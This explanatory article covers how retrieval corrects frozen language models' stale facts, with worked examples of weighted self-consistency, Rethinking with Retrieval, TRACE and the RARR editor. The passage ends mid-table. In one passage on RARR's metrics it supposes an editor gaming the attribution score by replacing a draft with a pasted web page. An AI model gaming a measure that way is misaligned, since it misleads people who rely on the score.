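# Correcting a frozen language model's facts with retrieved evidence

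## Why a fixed model needs outside facts, and how retrieval supplies them

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, and this training sets the values of billions of numbers called weights. Any fact the model can state without help comes from these weights, and researchers call this parametric, or stored, knowledge. The weights usually stay fixed after release, and the model is then called frozen. If one of its stored facts is wrong, the correction has to come from outside. Other software finds text or data in Wikipedia, in the Wikidata database or on the web, a step called retrieval, and gives it to the model at the time of use.

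The correct answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" changed between 22 June and 20 July 2026. On 22 June it was Victoria Starmer. *A decade of chaos* (The Business Times, 2026) includes a photograph of her that day outside 10 Downing Street with Keir Starmer, then prime minister. On 20 July it was Marie-France van Heel, the wife of Andy Burnham. *Meet Marie-France van Heel, Wife of Britain's New Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Cleary and Sutherland, 2026) describes the couple's arrival at Downing Street that day. Burnham was still in office on 24 October, according to *UK Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (Petrov, 2026).

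This is what researchers call a multi-hop question, because answering it takes two facts, who holds the office and whom that person married. Only the first fact changed in July. Burnham and van Heel married in October 2000, so a model may well have stored their marriage and still give the wrong name.

### How a false answer arises

Sometimes the training text never contained the fact. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, points to fields such as medicine and law, where models trained mostly on broad public text lack detailed knowledge but often answer confidently anyway. In other cases the training text contained a falsehood. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers train on trillions of tokens, too many to check by hand, so they rely on automatic filters and extra copies of documents from reliable sources. The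 training objective doesn't prevent a model from learning falsehoods, because it rewards the model for giving high probability to the sentences in its data, true or not.

A model can also fail to store a correct fact from its training data well enough, especially if the fact appeared on only a few pages or the model is small. Judging by the model's answers, this looks the same as failing to recall a fact it did store. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact. If the model could usually finish the passage, or answer a question at the end of it, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked four ordinary questions about the same fact, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may know where the band Oasis played its first gig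 (the Boardwalk club) but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

Calderon and colleagues tested models on facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Recall was worst for rare facts and reversed questions. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not give directly. The storage figure is probably too high to apply to facts in general, because developers tend to favour Wikipedia as training text and the test left out any fact that changes with time.

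When a model learns a new version of a fact, the old version stays in its weights. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) probed 67 models and identified at least 20 that had information about the reform. Fourteen of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses, so plain questions usually did not bring out the update stored in the weights. When the question opened with a date after the reform, the share rose, for some models to 100%. A likely reason is that decades of Vietnamese text use the old provinces and only a few months of it use the new ones.

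### The knowledge cutoff, and why retraining does not remove it

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model has no training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 30 April 2026 as that model's cutoff. Starmer was in office then, so a model with no later text would have evidence only for the answer "Victoria Starmer".

In practice, a model's knowledge cutoff is gradual. Anthropic publishes two dates for each of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable", and lists the end of the training data separately. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025 and the training data ends five months later, in July. Presumably the last months are thinly covered because much of what people will write about them had not been written when the training data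 ended.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured the edge directly in *FinCutBench*. They wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted them by the month each fact became public, and looked for the month when a model's accuracy without search levels off at its low point. For Haiku 4.5 that month was February 2025, which matches the reliable date, although the decline was too faint to detect once they split the questions by market. For GPT-6 Astra it was June 2026, two months past the official cutoff. OpenAI also discloses that it collected some of Astra's training data as late as August, so the data may contain a few traces of Burnham's arrival after all. A model's answer about its own cutoff is not reliable evidence. In the *LLMLagBench* (2025) comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, nine months before the date its developer gives.

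Could a developer simply retrain whenever something changes? Wang, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Your Own Knowledge*, set out the objections. Further training takes a great deal of computation, gives little control over exactly which facts change, and can overwrite things the model had right, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. People who use a closed model through a company's service cannot retrain it at all. (Weight editing, which alters selected weights to insert a particular fact, is cheaper and more precise but also needs access to the weights.)

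A model's facts can also be out of date by the time it is released. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with training data that ended in June, so its information about the British prime minister was already six weeks out of date. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the same cutoff, June 2026, for the newer Fable 5.2. A new model can have a later cutoff, but facts will keep changing after that date too.

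### What a frozen model still allows

Whoever runs a frozen model still controls its input text and can use it to supply newer facts. Anthropic does this in the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. According to a passage of the prompt published by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. These events came after Opus 5's training data ended, but the passage lets the model describe them correctly. A system prompt has room for only a few such notices, however, and nobody can foresee every question. Retrieval instead fetches text relevant to the question being asked.

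An operator can also sample the model by asking the same question several times with some randomness, then compare the answers. The operator can add helper programs, such as a search engine, a small classifier, or a second language model. None of this requires access to the model's internals.

Changing how a language model's output is decoded requires access to the scores the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary. Decoding software uses these scores to pick the next token. A program with access to them can raise some and lower others before that choice, for example to give a retrieved document more influence. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public. Companies that sell access to closed models often expose few or none of these scores, so *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* judges methods that depend on token probabilities unsuitable for proprietary models.

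### Finding the evidence

The oldest approach still in wide use matches words. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores a document D against a query by adding up one term for each query word w:

score = Σ idf(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × |D| / L))

Here f is the number of times w occurs in D, |D| is the document's length, L is the average length in the collection, and k and b are constants, often about 1.2 and 0.75. The factor idf(w) is large for words that few documents contain and close to zero for words like "the". The fraction limits the effect of repetition. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count a little under twice as much as one. BM25's weakness is that it matches only the words themselves. The headline "Meet Marie-France van Heel, Wife of Britain's New Prime Minister" shares "prime" and "minister" with our question, but "wife" doesn't count as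 a match for "married", nor does "Britain's" for "British".

Retrieval by embedding gets around this. An encoder, which is a small language model, turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers (its embedding), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system encodes the whole collection in advance, encodes the question when it arrives, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Dense Passage Retrieval, the standard design, uses one encoder for questions and another for passages. Training moves each question's embedding closer to that of the passage that answers it and further from those of other passages. The headline about van Heel should now rank high despite the different wording, but an article from June about Victoria Starmer probably will too, because similarity in meaning is a poor guide to which of two articles is current.

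A database avoids some of the ambiguity of prose. Wikidata, the free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, records facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Our question needs two of them:

- (United Kingdom, head of government, Andy Burnham)
- (Andy Burnham, spouse, Marie-France van Heel)

When the office changes hands, an editor updates the first triple, which changes the answer to the whole question without any edit to the second. Triples can also carry start and end dates. To use triples, a system needs entity linking, which identifies the entry that a phrase in the question refers to. A linker maps "the British prime minister" to the entry for that office, and maps "Burnham" in a news story to the politician rather than to Burnham-on-Sea. But much of what people want to know does not fit into triples. Calderon and colleagues abandoned them for their own test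 because facts in ordinary documents often involve several relations at once.

### Reasoning steps, votes and checks

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. For our question, it might be "The prime minister is Keir Starmer. Keir Starmer is married to Victoria Starmer. So the answer is Victoria Starmer." This helps with correction because a program can look up each claim separately. Here, the claim about the marriage is true but the claim about who is prime minister is out of date, which nobody could tell from the answer alone.

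Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and takes the most common final answer. If seven of ten chains end in Victoria Starmer, two in Akshata Murty (the wife of Rishi Sunak, an earlier prime minister) and one in Marie-France van Heel, the method answers Victoria Starmer. Voting removes errors that vary from chain to chain, but all ten chains draw on the same weights, so if the weights are out of date, the majority answer will tend to be too.

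Systems often compare an answer with evidence using an entailment model, a classifier that scores whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Given a report that Prime Minister Andy Burnham arrived with his wife, Marie-France van Heel, the model should give the statement "The prime minister is married to Victoria Starmer" a high score for contradiction. Given the June photograph's caption, it should score the same statement as supported. An entailment model measures faithfulness, meaning agreement with the retrieved text, so a faithful statement can still be false if that text is wrong or outdated.

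### Before, during or after the answer

How these parts fit together depends on when the search takes place. The survey of factuality by Wang and colleagues distinguishes retrieval before, during and after generation, and each has a drawback.

With retrieval before generation, the system searches for "Who is married to the British prime minister?" and places the best passages above the question before the model writes its answer. If the July article is among them, the model can take van Heel's name from it. The evidence shapes the answer from the first word, which, according to the survey, makes responses more accurate but less spontaneous and creative. A single search also has to find every fact the answer needs. If the top result is a page about the office that gives Burnham's name but no information about his family, the model has to rely on its stored knowledge for the name of his spouse.

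Retrieval during generation alternates reasoning with searching. The model begins to reason, and the system searches for the current prime minister, finds Burnham, and then searches for Burnham's wife. The second query can't be written without knowing the answer to the first, so this method suits multi-hop questions. It also catches an error before later sentences build on it. However, it slows the response because the model has to wait for each search.

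In retrieval after generation, or post-hoc correction, the model first drafts a complete answer. The system then looks for evidence and chooses among drafts, edits the text or has the model answer again. The draft makes a useful query because it contains the claims that need checking, but it can also mislead the search. For example, if a draft wrongly assumes that Keir Starmer is prime minister, a search for "Keir Starmer wife" will return pages correctly confirming that he is married to Victoria, but the error will remain. The system must also check whether he is prime minister. Long drafts carry another risk, which the survey calls hallucination snowballing: after an early mistake, a model tends to keep later text consistent with it, so one wrong name can make a whole paragraph wrong before any search begins.

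A search at any stage can produce a knowledge conflict, which is a contradiction between a retrieved text and the model's stored knowledge or between two retrieved texts. The July article contradicts the model's stored knowledge that Starmer is in office, and it also contradicts the June caption if a search returns both.

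## Rethinking with Retrieval: choosing the sampled answer that the evidence supports

The mildest form of post-hoc correction leaves the model's drafts unchanged and affects only which one is selected. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) adapts self-consistency, which takes a vote over several chains of thought, by weighting each chain according to how well its sentences agree with an outside source. The method needs no training and uses only the model's output, so it also works on a closed model.

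He and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), which is several generations behind current models, so gains of the same size should not be expected from a current model. But researchers were still using the voting rule in 2026.

### From sentences to votes

Rethinking with Retrieval first shows the model a few examples of step-by-step reasoning, then samples several chains of thought for the question, with enough randomness that they differ. Each chain consists of an explanation, usually a few short sentences, and a final answer. The experiments used 10 chains per question on two of the tests. They used 9 on the third, which has yes/no questions, because voting had worked better there with an odd number of chains (an even number can end in a tie).

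The system then checks every sentence of every explanation separately. When the outside source is Wikipedia, this takes three steps:

1. BM25, the word-matching formula, uses the sentence as its query and fetches the ten best paragraphs.
2. An embedding model called MPNet picks the one paragraph whose meaning is closest to the sentence.
3. An entailment model compares the sentence with that paragraph.

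This gives three numbers for a sentence s: its similarity to the paragraph, M(s); the entailment score, E(s), which is high if the paragraph supports the sentence; and the contradiction score, C(s). The weight of a whole chain R is a sum over its sentences:

f(R) = Σ [ M(s) × (M(s) > 0.5) + E(s) × (M(s) < 0.5) − C(s) ]

Each comparison in round brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. So a sentence earns its similarity score if that is above 0.5 and its entailment score otherwise, and in both cases it loses its contradiction score. The system then adds up the weights of all the chains that end in the same answer, and the answer with the largest total wins:

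chosen answer = the P that maximises Σ 1(Pᵢ = P) × f(Rᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the answer of chain Rᵢ, and the term 1(Pᵢ = P) is 1 if that answer is P and 0 otherwise. If every weight were 1, this would be ordinary self-consistency.

The formula ignores the entailment score when the system finds a closely matching paragraph, so a sentence gets credit just for being on the same topic as the paragraph, and only the contradiction score can penalize errors. The formula also adds sentence scores instead of averaging them, so a long explanation tends to outweigh a short one. A chain's weight can even be negative, in which case the chain lowers the total for the answer it supports.

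### Did Aristotle use a laptop?

"Rethinking with Retrieval" illustrates the method with three possible reasoning chains for the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The first dates Aristotle's death to 2000 and the first laptop to 1980, and concludes that he used one. The second correctly dates his death to 322 BC but dates the first laptop to 2000, and answers no. The third gets both dates right and also answers no. One Wikipedia paragraph gives Aristotle's dates as 384–322 BC, and another dates the first laptop, the Epson HX-20, to 1980.

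The scores below are invented, to show the arithmetic. They leave out each chain's concluding sentence.

| Sentence | M | E | C | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle died in 2000. | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| Aristotle died in 322 BC. | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| The first laptop was invented in 1980. | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| The first laptop was invented in 2000. | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.97 | −0.19 |

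The chain that answers yes gets −0.25 + 0.79 = 0.54. The chain with the wrong laptop date gets 0.74 − 0.19 = 0.55, and the fully correct chain gets 0.74 + 0.79 = 1.53. These last two chains both answer no, so "no" wins by 2.08 to 0.54.

An unweighted vote would also have chosen "no", by two to one. The weights matter when the majority is wrong. If the model had produced the "yes" chain twice and the fully correct chain once, self-consistency would have chosen "yes", but the weighted totals would be 1.08 for "yes" and 1.53 for "no", so the evidence would change the answer to "no". With a third copy of the "yes" chain, however, the total for "yes" would rise to 1.62 and "yes" would win again. Each "yes" chain gets about a third of the correct chain's weight because one of its two facts is true.

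The method also does little to catch errors of inference. When asked whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan, GPT-3 gave the mountain's height as 3,776 metres and the sea's depth as about 3,741 metres, both close to the reference figures. It then wrongly concluded that the top would not stick out, an error that checking those two facts would not reveal.

### The three tests

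StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions whose wording hides the steps needed to answer them. The Aristotle question comes from it. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" would be too easy because it gives the steps away. An average question needs about three steps. *Rethinking with Retrieval* used Wikipedia as evidence and tested on 229 questions, a random tenth of the public training set, because the annotations for the official test set are not public. The benchmark is still in use. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models on it, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to study how to estimate a model's error rate from a handful of questions.

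TempQuestions is a set of questions about facts that hold at a particular time. Rethinking with Retrieval uses the ones that give the time only indirectly, such as "who was governor of oregon when shanghai noon was released?" To answer, a model needs the film's release date (May 2000) and then the governor in office on that date (John Kitzhaber), so this is a multi-hop question much like the one about the prime minister's spouse. The paper uses six of these questions as examples in the prompt and the other 169 for the test. It scores answers by exact match, meaning that an answer has to equal the reference after simple clean-up.

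The evidence for TempQuestions came from Wikidata. An entity linker found the entries that each sentence mentioned, and a program used templates to turn the time-related facts in those entries into sentences. The entailment model's contradiction scores were unreliable on these stilted sentences, so He and colleagues dropped them and scored each sentence as M(s) + E(s). A false date could still keep a sentence from earning points, but contradicting the evidence no longer lowered its score.

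INFOTABS pairs a table from a Wikipedia info-box with a claim about it, and the model has to decide whether the claim is true. For example, a table lists the birth date and two marriages of Charles, then Prince of Wales, and the claim is that he "was born in 1948 and has been married twice". The outside sources here were WordNet and ConceptNet, two databases of relations between words and everyday concepts, which can link "married" in the claim to "spouse" in the table. The system also checked each sentence against the table itself, rewritten as text. Rethinking with Retrieval used only claims that the table supports or contradicts, which left 1,200 claims, half of them true.

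The results for GPT-3, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Test | Direct answer, no examples in the prompt | Direct answer, with examples | One chain of thought | Self-consistency | Rethinking with Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 58.08 | 63.32 | 65.94 | 73.36 | 77.73 |
| TempQuestions | 28.40 | 29.59 | 33.14 | 37.28 | 39.05 |
| INFOTABS | 82.00 | 83.08 | 83.33 | 84.00 | 84.83 |

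The method scored highest on all three tests. Self-consistency is the baseline to compare it with, since it uses the same number of samples but no evidence. On StrategyQA, self-consistency's simple voting added 7.4 points to a single chain of thought, and weighting the votes by the evidence added another 4.4.

### What ten questions can show

The gains over self-consistency are small when counted in questions. The number of correct answers rose from 168 to 178 out of 229 on StrategyQA, from 63 to 66 out of 169 on TempQuestions, and from 1,008 to 1,018 out of 1,200 on INFOTABS.

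Both methods answered the same questions, so the comparison depends on how many answers the evidence corrected and how many it spoiled. Rethinking with Retrieval reports only the totals. If the evidence corrected ten StrategyQA answers and spoiled none, luck is an unlikely explanation, because flipping a coin for each changed answer would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. If it corrected 15 and spoiled 5, that probability rises to about 4%, and if it corrected 20 and spoiled 10, to about 10%. The StrategyQA gain is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

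We can conclude almost nothing from the three extra correct answers on TempQuestions. Even if the evidence corrected three answers and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, one time in four. The significance of the INFOTABS gain, like that of StrategyQA's, depends on how many answers were corrected and how many were spoiled, which is unknown. If 30 were corrected and 20 spoiled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 20% of the time.

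The StrategyQA figure may also be too high because "Rethinking with Retrieval" tried three ways of retrieving paragraphs on the same 229 questions and reported the best result as its main one. This favours whichever method got lucky on those questions, although the second-best method got only one fewer right.

### Where the gain came from

In one comparison, He and colleagues searched with the original question instead of with each sentence of the reasoning, and left the rest of the method unchanged. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell from 77.73% to 73.36%, the same score as self-consistency. On TempQuestions, it fell from 39.05% to 36.69%, one question below self-consistency. (The paper's table labels this second column "Tabular", but 39.05 is the TempQuestions score and the accompanying text discusses temporal reasoning.) A search for "The first laptop was invented in 2000" is more likely to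 return a paragraph with the date of the first laptop than a search for "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", even though the first sentence is false.

The choice of retriever mattered even more. Replacing BM25 with Dense Passage Retrieval, the standard embedding design, lowered StrategyQA accuracy to 58.52%. That is 34 fewer correct answers than ignoring the evidence, and about the same accuracy as GPT-3 answering directly with no examples. One likely reason is that Dense Passage Retrieval was trained to match questions with passages, whereas the queries here are statements. Using both retrievers together gave 77.29%. Poor evidence can harm a weighted vote, because an irrelevant or misread paragraph can shift weight from a good chain to a bad one.

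On INFOTABS, the outside databases contributed almost nothing. The method scored 84.75% with the table as its only evidence and 84.83% with WordNet and ConceptNet added, a difference of one claim in 1,200. With the databases alone it scored 79.92%, well below self-consistency. So the small gain on this test came from checking the model's sentences against a table that was already in the prompt. Such checking is useful, but it doesn't correct anything in the model's stored knowledge.

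When He and colleagues replaced their search results with the evidence paragraphs that StrategyQA provides for each question, which approximates perfect retrieval, the weighted vote reached 79.91%, only five more questions correct. They also gave GPT-3 the short supporting facts that accompany each question and let it reason from them, which raised accuracy from 65.94% with no facts to 91.70%.

Most of GPT-3's mistakes on StrategyQA therefore involved facts it lacked or got wrong, and choosing among its answers recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of supplying the missing facts, because the supporting facts also reveal the reasoning steps. For the question of whether Lil Jon's top-ranked Billboard song was a collaboration with a member of The Lox, they include the song's title, its artists and the members of The Lox, so the model has little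 left to do except compare two lists.

### Rebuilding the explanation

The Lil Jon question also shows why a correct answer may not be enough. GPT-3 correctly answered no, but its explanation named the wrong song, "Get Low" instead of "Yeah", which leaves the reader with a false belief. *Rethinking with Retrieval* tests two variants that correct the facts in an explanation before drawing a conclusion from it.

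Fact selection combines well-supported sentences from different chains. The system starts with the chain that the evidence supports best and uses embeddings to group the sentences of all the chains by topic. It then replaces each sentence in the starting chain with the best-supported sentence from the same group. Suppose the model had produced only the two Aristotle chains that each contain an error. Fact selection would take Aristotle's death in 322 BC from one and the laptop's invention in 1980 from the other, producing an explanation that appears in neither chain.

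Fact generation writes new sentences from the evidence. A program generates a question for each named entity (such as a person or a date) in the leading chain, like "When did Aristotle die?" A question-answering model finds the answer in the evidence paragraph, and another model turns the question and answer into a statement, "Aristotle died in 322 BC." Simple rules based on the entailment and contradiction scores then determine whether the method uses this statement or the one from fact selection.

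In both variants, a smaller model called UnifiedQA reads the repaired facts and gives the final answer. By itself it scored only 58.95% on StrategyQA, but with the somewhat noisy generated facts it scored 78.60%, compared with GPT-3's 76.42%.

Rethinking with Retrieval compared the variants using StrategyQA's own evidence paragraphs and a stricter score, which ignores similarity and counts entailment only at 0.6 or above and contradiction only at 0.99 or above. Picking the single best-supported chain, with no vote, gave 76.86% accuracy, while fact selection and fact generation each gave 78.60%. None of these beat the plain weighted vote, which reached 79.91%, or three more correct answers than fact selection or fact generation.

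Rethinking with Retrieval did better on faithfulness to the evidence, which rose from 38.73% for a single chain of thought to 50.02% for the best-supported chain, 54.11% with fact selection and 54.54% with fact generation. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because the same entailment model helped to choose the sentences and then scored them. If it wrongly classifies a sentence as supported during selection, it will repeat the error when scoring.

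Fact generation can produce an answer that no sample contained. Given the chain in which Aristotle dies in 2000, it can replace the date and conclude that he did not use a laptop. Later systems are built around this kind of correction. RARR edits the text instead of choosing among samples, and Verify-and-Edit corrects the reasoning and has the model answer again.

### The ceiling on selection

A weighted vote can only return an answer that at least one sample contains. Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026), in *TRACE*, separate the two things that have to go right:

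accuracy = coverage × selection success

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct, and selection success is how often the system picks a correct sample when there is one. Evidence weights can improve selection success but not coverage. If each sample for a question independently has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of K samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Ten samples give an 89% chance when p = 0.2 but only 1% when p = 0.001, and in the second case even a hundred samples give less than 10%.

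Zhou and colleagues give an example in which evidence could improve on voting. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.2 and gives two different wrong answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. As the number of samples grows, it becomes almost certain that at least one is correct, but also that an unweighted vote will choose the more common wrong answer. Choosing the correct answer therefore requires information other than how often each answer appears.

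So the method suits questions that the model answers correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. Calderon and colleagues found that recent models store many facts they often fail to recall, and if recall succeeds in some samples, evidence can help identify them. The method is less suited to facts that changed after the knowledge cutoff. In the earlier example of ten chains about the prime minister's spouse, seven ended in Victoria Starmer and one in Marie-France van Heel. Each Starmer chain contains a true sentence about the marriage, so with weights like those in the Aristotle example, the seven chains total 3.78 and the wrong answer beats the correct chain, which gets 1.53. A model trained on no text from after June 2026 would be unlikely to produce even one van Heel chain, and weighting the chains can't select an answer that none of them contains.

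StrategyQA partly hides this problem because its questions are yes/no, so whenever the samples disagree, one of them is right. TempQuestions has open answers, which makes it a more realistic test of the ceiling. On that dataset, the method answered three more questions correctly.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers to science and trivia questions from nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's default answer. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so. If this also holds for the far larger models of 2026, choosing among samples cannot fix a growing share of the remaining errors.

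Sampling from more than one model partly avoids this problem. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A pool of answers from both models should therefore contain more correct answers than a pool of the same size from either one alone.

### Evidence-weighted votes on newer models

The voting rule is now called weighted self-consistency. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives the same formula but replaces f(R) with the score of a verifier, which is any program that rates a finished chain. The way the verifier gets its evidence has changed the most.

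Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, used a language model as the verifier and let it search the web. Its weights stay frozen, and only its instructions differ from those of the model that looks for answers. The verifier receives a question and a proposed answer, searches for evidence on whether the answer meets the question's conditions, and gives a confidence score. This score then weights the answer in the vote. One of their examples asks for a video game from 1992 and describes other games in its series. Finding the game from this description is hard, but checking a proposed title against the year and the other details takes only a few searches.

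This differs from Rethinking with Retrieval, which checks every sentence of the reasoning. Here, a chain of true but irrelevant sentences gets no credit if its answer doesn't meet the conditions in the question.

The test was BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are very hard to find on the web. With GLM-4.5, an unweighted vote over 8 samples got 35.7% right. Increasing the samples to 32 raised this to 40.8% but took about 560 more search calls per question. Adding the verifier to the original 8 samples gave 45% with only about 100 more calls, because GLM-4.5 needed about 75 calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. These figures come from a random sample of 100 questions, so the verifier's gain is about nine questions, and the caution about StrategyQA applies here too.

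The advantage also depends on the task. On another benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, checking an answer was nearly as hard as finding it, and Zeng and colleagues didn't use a verifier there. Although Tongyi DeepResearch was built for long searches, it did poorly as a verifier, so they used GLM-4.5 to check its answers.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the extra searches by sampling from search agents, which are models that search repeatedly while they reason. Each sample therefore already includes the pages the agent found. Their TRACE system links samples in which the agent opened the same document, even if it read different passages, and a small neural network scores each answer using this shared evidence. The agents stay frozen, but the small network has to be trained on questions with known answers, a step He and colleagues did not need.

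Averaged over three benchmarks and two agents, at least one of 16 samples had the correct answer for 90.9% of questions. An unweighted vote chose correctly for 75.5% and TRACE for 78.6%, so TRACE achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement over the vote. When Zhou and colleagues removed the links between samples, accuracy fell to 72.7%, below the unweighted vote. As with Dense Passage Retrieval on StrategyQA, using evidence badly gave worse results than using none. TRACE helped least with agents trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), gaining between 0.3 and 0.7 points on shorter questions. These agents retrieved nearly the same passages across samples, which left less independent evidence to compare.

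Checking every sentence of every sampled answer repeats work when many answers contain the same claim. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checks a shared claim once and applies the result to all the answers. If the evidence supports the claim, answers that assert it are ranked higher and answers that deny it are ranked lower. The method skips claims on which all the leading answers agree, since checking them could not change which answer wins. In an idealised case with 64 answers, one for each combination of six true-or-false claims, checking the six claims individually finds the right answer, while checking whole answers takes 60 attempts to exceed a 95% chance of finding it.

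Their evidence came from medical images rather than retrieved text, but in both cases selection can succeed only if a correct answer is among the samples. Checking answers against the evidence corrected some of the majority vote's mistakes, provided the evidence was reliable and distinguished between the leading candidates. Pools of 16 samples contained a correct answer for 82.1% of questions on the easiest of the four tests and 61.5% on the hardest, so even perfect checking would have left more than a third of the questions on the hardest test wrong.

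## RARR: editing a finished text to agree with its sources

Editing a draft avoids the limit on selection, because a fact can go straight from a web page into the text. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) edits a single finished text in this way and attaches its sources. The name stands for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, and a statement has attribution if a reader can trace it to a source that supports it. RARR works outside the model that wrote the draft, so it can edit the output of any frozen model, open or closed.

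### From draft to edit

Gao and colleagues used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, for most of the steps. They did not train it for the job but put a few worked examples in each prompt. One example starts from a short draft with four claims: the nose switches back and forth between nostrils, it does so about every 45 minutes during sleep, the switching prevents a build-up of mucus, and its name is the nasal cycle. RARR processes a draft like this as follows:

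1. PaLM writes questions that cover all the claims, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?" It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
2. The system enters each question into Google Search, takes five pages and cuts them into overlapping snippets of four sentences. A small ranking model keeps the snippet most relevant to the question. For the question about frequency, the snippet describes a small 2016 study in which congestion moved from one nostril to the other about every two hours on average.
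3. PaLM works out which answer the draft implies and which answer the snippet implies. Here they disagree, 45 minutes against two hours.
4. If there is a disagreement, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites the draft with as few other changes as possible. "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours". If there is none, the draft stays as it is.
5. The system rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the draft, because edits that large tend to replace the draft with the evidence.
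6. The next question starts from the edited draft. At the end, the system attaches up to five snippets, choosing the set that best covers all the questions.

The edited draft says the two-hour interval applies during sleep, but the snippet gives an average and doesn't mention sleep. The test in step 3 can miss a qualification like this because it compares answers to one narrow question.

The results are worse without that test. One draft said that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The search found a page on invasive species that said ships' ballast water is a major route for foreign marine life in general. This doesn't contradict the draft, but PaLM changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water" when Gao and colleagues removed the test and made the model edit for every snippet.

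### Attribution and preservation

Gao and colleagues score an edited text y against its attached sources A by taking the average over its sentences s:

attribution = average of AIS(s, A)

A sentence's AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources) score is 1 if a human judge agrees that the sources fully support the sentence and 0 otherwise, so attribution is the share of fully supported sentences. For quick tests, an entailment model replaces the judge, and each sentence's score is its highest entailment score against any single source.

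An editor can easily game this measure. If it throws the draft away and pastes in any web page it found, every sentence has a perfect source, namely the page itself. The second measure, preservation, is there to penalise this. Its first part compares the edited text y with the draft x:

character preservation = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Lev(x, y) is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns x into y. The nasal-cycle draft has 170 characters and the edit takes 7 changes, which gives 1 − 7/170, or 0.96. The second part is 1 if a judge decides that the edit completely preserves the draft's intent, and 0 otherwise. The preservation score, P, is the product of the two parts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of attribution A and preservation P, 2AP / (A + P), which is low if either is low.

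Neither measure tests whether a claim is true, and a claim counts as supported if one source backs it, even if five others contradict it. Still, the pairing has lasted as a way to judge an editor. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still recommends reporting both the newly supported claims and how much of the original answer's supported content survived.

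### Results against EFEC and LaMDA

Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two earlier editors. Thorne and Vlachos introduced the first, EFEC, in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2021). To train a corrector on fact-checking data that contained claims and evidence but no corrections, they masked parts of each claim and trained the T5 model to fill the gaps using the evidence. (*Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) still uses masking, but a prompted language model fills the gaps.) Gao and colleagues used a fully supervised version of EFEC, which had performed best, and gave it the snippets that RARR had found.

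The second, LaMDA, is a Google dialogue model that drafts a reply, searches, and revises the reply. Its input must be a conversation, so for texts that weren't dialogue, Gao and colleagues added the user request "Tell me something interesting."

The two tests below use drafts written by PaLM. One has 150 factual answers to questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and the other has 150 reasoning chains for yes/no questions from StrategyQA. All scores are percentages based on human judgments.

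| Drafts | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent preserved | Combined preservation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Factual answers | LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
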